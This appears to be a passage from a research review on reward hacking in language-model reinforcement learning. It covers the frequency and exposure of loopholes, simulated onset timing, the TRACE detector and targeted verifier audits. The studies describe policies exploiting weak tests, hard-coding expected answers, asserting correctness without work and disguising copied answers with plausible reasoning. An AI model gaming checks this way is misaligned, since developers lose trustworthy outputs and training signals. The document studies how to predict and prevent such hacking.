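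By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The problem descriptions included hints that made it possible to work out each loophole. The researchers tried many versions of the training. The slow rise they measured was partly spurious, because some programs counted as hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

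EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't easily generalize hacking from one problem to another. In a separate experiment, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited less than 5%.

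Another possible explanation is the number of loopholes. In the LeetCode set, a trick that works once works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behavior. With 26 kinds of loophole spread over 750 problems, each kind covers about 29 problems on average, and succeeding with one does little to help the model exploit another. The two projects also differed in model size and training settings, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

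Earlier training also matters because it sets how often the model uses a shortcut when reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies an arithmetic game in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly, and counts an output as a hack if it earns the training reward but no true reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that *Countdown-Code* found that making about 1% of the fine-tuning examples hacks was enough for the behavior to resurface in reinforcement learning.

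### How far the starting frequency predicts the outcome

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) directly measured the effect of starting frequency. The researchers asked a small Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one word. They repeated the experiment with words that the model used more or less often before training.

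| Rewarded word | Share of outputs before training | Steps until half of outputs contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

More frequent words took over sooner, but even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of outputs by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no frequency above zero is low enough to be safe. The order of the three rarest words is less certain than it appears in the table. Their frequencies match one, two and three outputs out of 640, so a few more samples could have changed the order. "Copper" also fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key, while the model had to write a different sort of story to mention a Tuesday.

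Besides frequency, the visible reward and the instructions affected how quickly the hidden word took over. In another set of runs, the visible task was to write a short text that followed several rules, and the hidden word was "silver". The word took over after 38 steps when the visible reward required passing every rule, which the model almost never managed. It took over after 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, and after 77 steps when seven rules counted and the model could improve gradually. Telling the model to avoid metals and metallic colors made the word take over sooner, at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a larger model.

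A secretly rewarded word always earns its bonus, but a real verifier accepts some wrong outputs more often than others. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

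The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge, and tracked 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. At least one of these patterns took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. For six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

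This is the most direct evidence that an audit before training can predict which shortcut a policy will learn first. An important limit is that the researchers first fine-tuned the model to produce the 14 patterns more often, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 outputs contained any of them. Without that fine-tuning, no pattern took over within 300 steps. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over either. This threshold doesn't carry over to other set-ups, because the LeetCode loophole started at about 0.23 attempts per step and dominated within 200 steps.

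### Simulating a run before paying for it

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) are more skeptical about starting frequency in *SimHack*. They collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, covering 33 combinations of settings, which they call recipes. One of their two loopholes works like the one from December 2025, and the other lets a program pass by handling only the examples in the description. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks.

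A policy that hacked more often before training could reach the onset much later than one that hacked less. Even with the same starting policy, the timing depended on the order of the problems, the number of outputs per problem and the learning rate. It also varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

These findings mostly address a different question from that of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a run, where the learning rate and the order of problems are the same for every pattern. Deng and colleagues compared timing across runs, where these conditions vary. Starting frequency can therefore help rank the shortcuts in a dataset and still be a poor guide to when the policy will adopt one.

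To predict the timing, they built a simulator that ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each problem, it stores only the probabilities of a correct output, a hack and anything else. It then imitates training:

1. It picks the problems that the recipe schedules for the current step.
2. It draws random outcomes for each problem from the stored probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for all problems and moves on to the next step.

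The update has roughly this form:

new probabilities ∝ α × current probabilities + β

Here α scales the existing tendencies and β adds a shift. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The program estimates these effects from a few real runs, then simulates a new recipe 100 times to get a range of likely onsets.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much individual runs vary by chance. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because hacking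 never reached half of the outputs and the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The simulation takes almost no compute, and the 10 small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. But the method also needs good estimates of the starting probabilities. For the main loophole, the researchers drew 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems, or about a million in total, while a 200-step training run with 256 outputs per step generates only about 51,000. The simulator therefore saves the most compute when a developer wants to compare many recipes for the same starting policy.

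The simulator can be used to choose the order of the training problems. The researchers designed several orders by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation and trained real policies on them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Part of the gain may come from the hand-made designs rather than the selection by simulation. A fair test of the selection would also train policies on the rejected orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to early hacking, possibly because the hard problems then come late, when few correct outputs are left to compete with the hacks.

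The simulator also ranks problems by β, which measures how strongly a hack on one problem raises the rate of hacking on others. The most frequent failures aren't necessarily the most influential. With the second loophole, wrong programs that passed the examples were fairly common before training and clear hard-coding of the expected results was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually became dominant. The ranking comes from a fitted model, so an auditor should treat it as a list of problems to inspect first.

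In the LeetCode runs, hacking also began earlier with more outputs per problem, whereas larger groups made learning less likely in the puzzle game. The results differ because the researchers held different things fixed. In the game, larger groups meant fewer groups. In the LeetCode runs, the number of problems per step stayed the same, so going from 16 to 64 outputs per problem quadrupled the total number of outputs and made each group more likely to contain a hack.

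### Easy to find and easy to exploit

A shortcut that appears late may still spread quickly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the two stages separately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their terms, discoverability determines how soon a policy finds a judge's bias, and exploitability determines how quickly its use of the bias grows after that.

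Their reward combines the score of an ordinary judge with a bonus for one chosen feature:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers record the two parts of the reward separately, so they can see when the policy starts to optimize the bonus instead of quality. They tried four features on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases.

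To explain the differences in timing, they looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They calculated an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature is among successful and unsuccessful outputs. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common among successful outputs. If 30% of successful outputs and 45% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 0.52.

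| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a feature sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with success. Training on the real task already reinforces such a feature, so it becomes more common before the policy responds to the bonus. The evidence is weak because, with only three cases per dataset, this ordering would appear in both datasets by chance one time in 36. The relationship is also looser across datasets, since a ratio of 0.86 corresponded to an onset at step 301 in one and a ratio of 0.91 to an onset at step 91 in the other.

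After the onset, five of the six features spread rapidly, but the fixed format did not. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the format spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that a policy's ability to produce a feature limits how fast it can exploit that feature, although this depends mainly on one case.

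Auditors can measure both quantities on outputs from the starting policy. However, the two cases without hacking are a reason for caution, because the researchers suspect that the rewarded features were too rare in those datasets for the policy to find in the time available. A longer run might have led to hacking.

### How early is the reward secure?

Reading a trained policy's reasoning may not reveal whether it has learned a shortcut that nobody planted, because the policy can copy a leaked answer and still write a plausible derivation. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called TRACE, which measures how much of its reasoning the policy needs before it can earn the reward.

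The auditor cuts the written reasoning at several points and makes the policy answer immediately after each cut. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per cut and averaged the rewards from the verifier used in training. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this average plotted against the percentage of reasoning kept.

Suppose the reasoning is cut off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. An honest policy might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and a policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The area under each reward curve is roughly the average of its five values, so the honest policy scores about 0.32 and the copying policy about 0.96. A cut at 0% would be the no-reasoning guess test, applied to the trained policy. The auditor flags an output if its score exceeds the policy's average score before training.

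Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested the method on policies they had trained with planted loopholes. In some runs the prompt contained a disguised form of the answer, and in others the verifier accepted a whole class of wrong answers. They identified the outputs that depended on a leaked answer by replacing that answer with a wrong one and checking whether the policy still succeeded, an approach similar to a contrast set.

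For a policy trained with leaked mathematics answers, TRACE had an F1 score close to 1.0, while a large language model that read the reasoning scored near 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1. TRACE also worked when only about a quarter of the training problems contained a leak, which is closer to a real dataset with one faulty source.

The researchers then tested whether the scores could reveal an unknown loophole. They divided the outputs into two clusters by TRACE score and had a language model describe how the clusters differed. The model identified the leaked answers, but not when a reasoning monitor had formed the clusters. However, the prompt already included the information that hacked cases usually have a hint at the start of the question. This shows that TRACE can sort the outputs usefully, but is weak evidence that it can find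 a loophole nobody suspects.

TRACE assumes that the shortcut takes less work than the task, and it fails when that isn't so or when the reasoning is a poor measure of work:

- **Guessable questions.** A policy can pick a multiple-choice option before it reasons, so the score rises without any leak or faulty verifier.
- **Overthinking.** A policy that keeps writing after it has found the answer gets a high score for honest work.
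- **A starting policy that already hacks.** This raises the threshold, so the auditor misses more hacks.
- **No written reasoning.** One small policy learned to skip its reasoning altogether, which left nothing to cut.

Developers also can't safely use the score as a training penalty. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a policy trained this way would learn to hack only at the end of its reasoning, though they didn't test this.

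In another experiment, the leaked answer was replaced with a calculation of one to three steps, which made the shortcut harder to use. The policy took longer to exploit it but eventually earned nearly full reward in every version. A short pilot run may therefore miss a harder shortcut that the policy could learn in a longer run.

### Spending a few reliable checks

Developers often have a better verifier than the one they train with, such as a full test suite, but it's impractical to run on every output. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which outputs to check. They used the LeetCode environment from December 2025 and the game from *Countdown-Code*, and started from policies that already hacked about a quarter of the time.

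Their method first checks the groups in which the fewest outputs passed the ordinary verifier. If a hack is the only one of 16 outputs to pass, it gets an advantage of +3.9, but if 12 pass, each gets about +0.58. Catching a hack in the first case therefore removes much more reinforcement.

The reward for a caught hack matters as well. Suppose four outputs in a group are hacks and the other 12 are ordinary failures. If the four caught hacks get the same reward as a failure, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead move the reward as far below that of a failure as it was above it:

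corrected reward = 2 × reward for a failure − reward for a pass

In the LeetCode runs, a pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught hack earned −2.5. This exactly reverses the advantages in the example, and the policy learns to avoid the hack.

With enough budget to check about a third of passing outputs, targeting the groups with the fewest passes brought LeetCode hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty for caught hacks, left hacking at 36% to 52% of outputs, compared with 53% without any checks. Targeting also used only about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of passing outputs and shrank as hacks disappeared. Without the penalty, when caught hacks received the same reward as failures, targeting was no better than choosing groups at random.

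A budget of 20% was enough, but at 10% hacking stayed at 40% to 45%. The experiments lasted only 40 steps and assumed that the stronger verifier was always right. If that verifier has its own blind spots, training would push the policy toward them.

The study also tested whether a run's effect on hacking can be predicted beforehand. The prediction comes from adding up the advantages that hacked outputs would get on about 1,000 problems, after the planned checks and penalties. If the total is negative, training should suppress hacking. The sign of the total correctly predicted 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions Li and colleagues had recorded in advance. They didn't compare it with a simpler rule, and the size of the total didn't show which method would work best. All these policies were already hacking, so the result concerns whether a shortcut will persist rather than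 whether a policy will find it.

### Reading a shortcut-reward figure

An audit compares shortcut reward with the floor, but training compares each output with the policy's other outputs. A shortcut therefore gains ground when it earns more than the policy currently does. If the policy is about equally good at every problem, the average advantage of an output that takes the shortcut is:

average advantage = (s − q) ÷ √(q × (1 − q))

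Here s is the shortcut's average reward and q is the policy's current average reward. In the counting dataset, always writing "2" earns 0.55 on average, whatever the policy's accuracy. The result is about +0.31 for a policy that gets 40% of the problems right, so training encourages the habit, and about −0.33 for one that gets 70% right, so training discourages it.

Lyu and colleagues multiplied a similar formula by how often the pattern appears. This score was slightly better than exposure at separating patterns that took over from those that didn't. It also helps explain the one wrong prediction in four runs where they blocked a pattern by rule. In that run, the pattern they expected to win never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% for the starting policy's outputs in general.

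An average over the whole dataset can hide the risk that a policy will learn a shortcut, because few policies are equally good at every problem. A policy that counts small numbers well but never gets large ones right could learn to count when the numbers are small and guess when they are large. Lyu and colleagues saw patterns become dominant only on problems the starting policy rarely solved. Auditors should therefore calculate shortcut reward separately for problems the policy usually solves, sometimes solves and almost never solves.

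The reward figure also needs to be reported with how often the shortcut appears in outputs. With 256 outputs per step, a shortcut that earns 0.9 but appears in 0.01% of outputs brings in a total reward of about 0.02 per step, while one that earns 0.2 but appears in 5% of outputs brings in about 2.6. The second is likely to spread first, but an audit that ranked shortcuts by reward alone would rank it below the first.

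The frequency of rare shortcuts is hard to measure. If an auditor reads 4,000 outputs and finds no example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, close to the 0.09% at which the LeetCode loophole started before it took over. Researchers at EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with fewer samples. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to hack, began the original model's outputs with the copy's reasoning, and corrected for how rarely the original would begin that way. Early in training, the estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude.

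A shortcut's reward may better predict whether a long run ends with it than whether the run begins with it. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern began to spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, only a response that earns more can still get a positive advantage. But the policy must still produce the better shortcut at least occasionally. In another run, the policy had stopped producing it by the time the first pattern took over, and the first pattern stayed.
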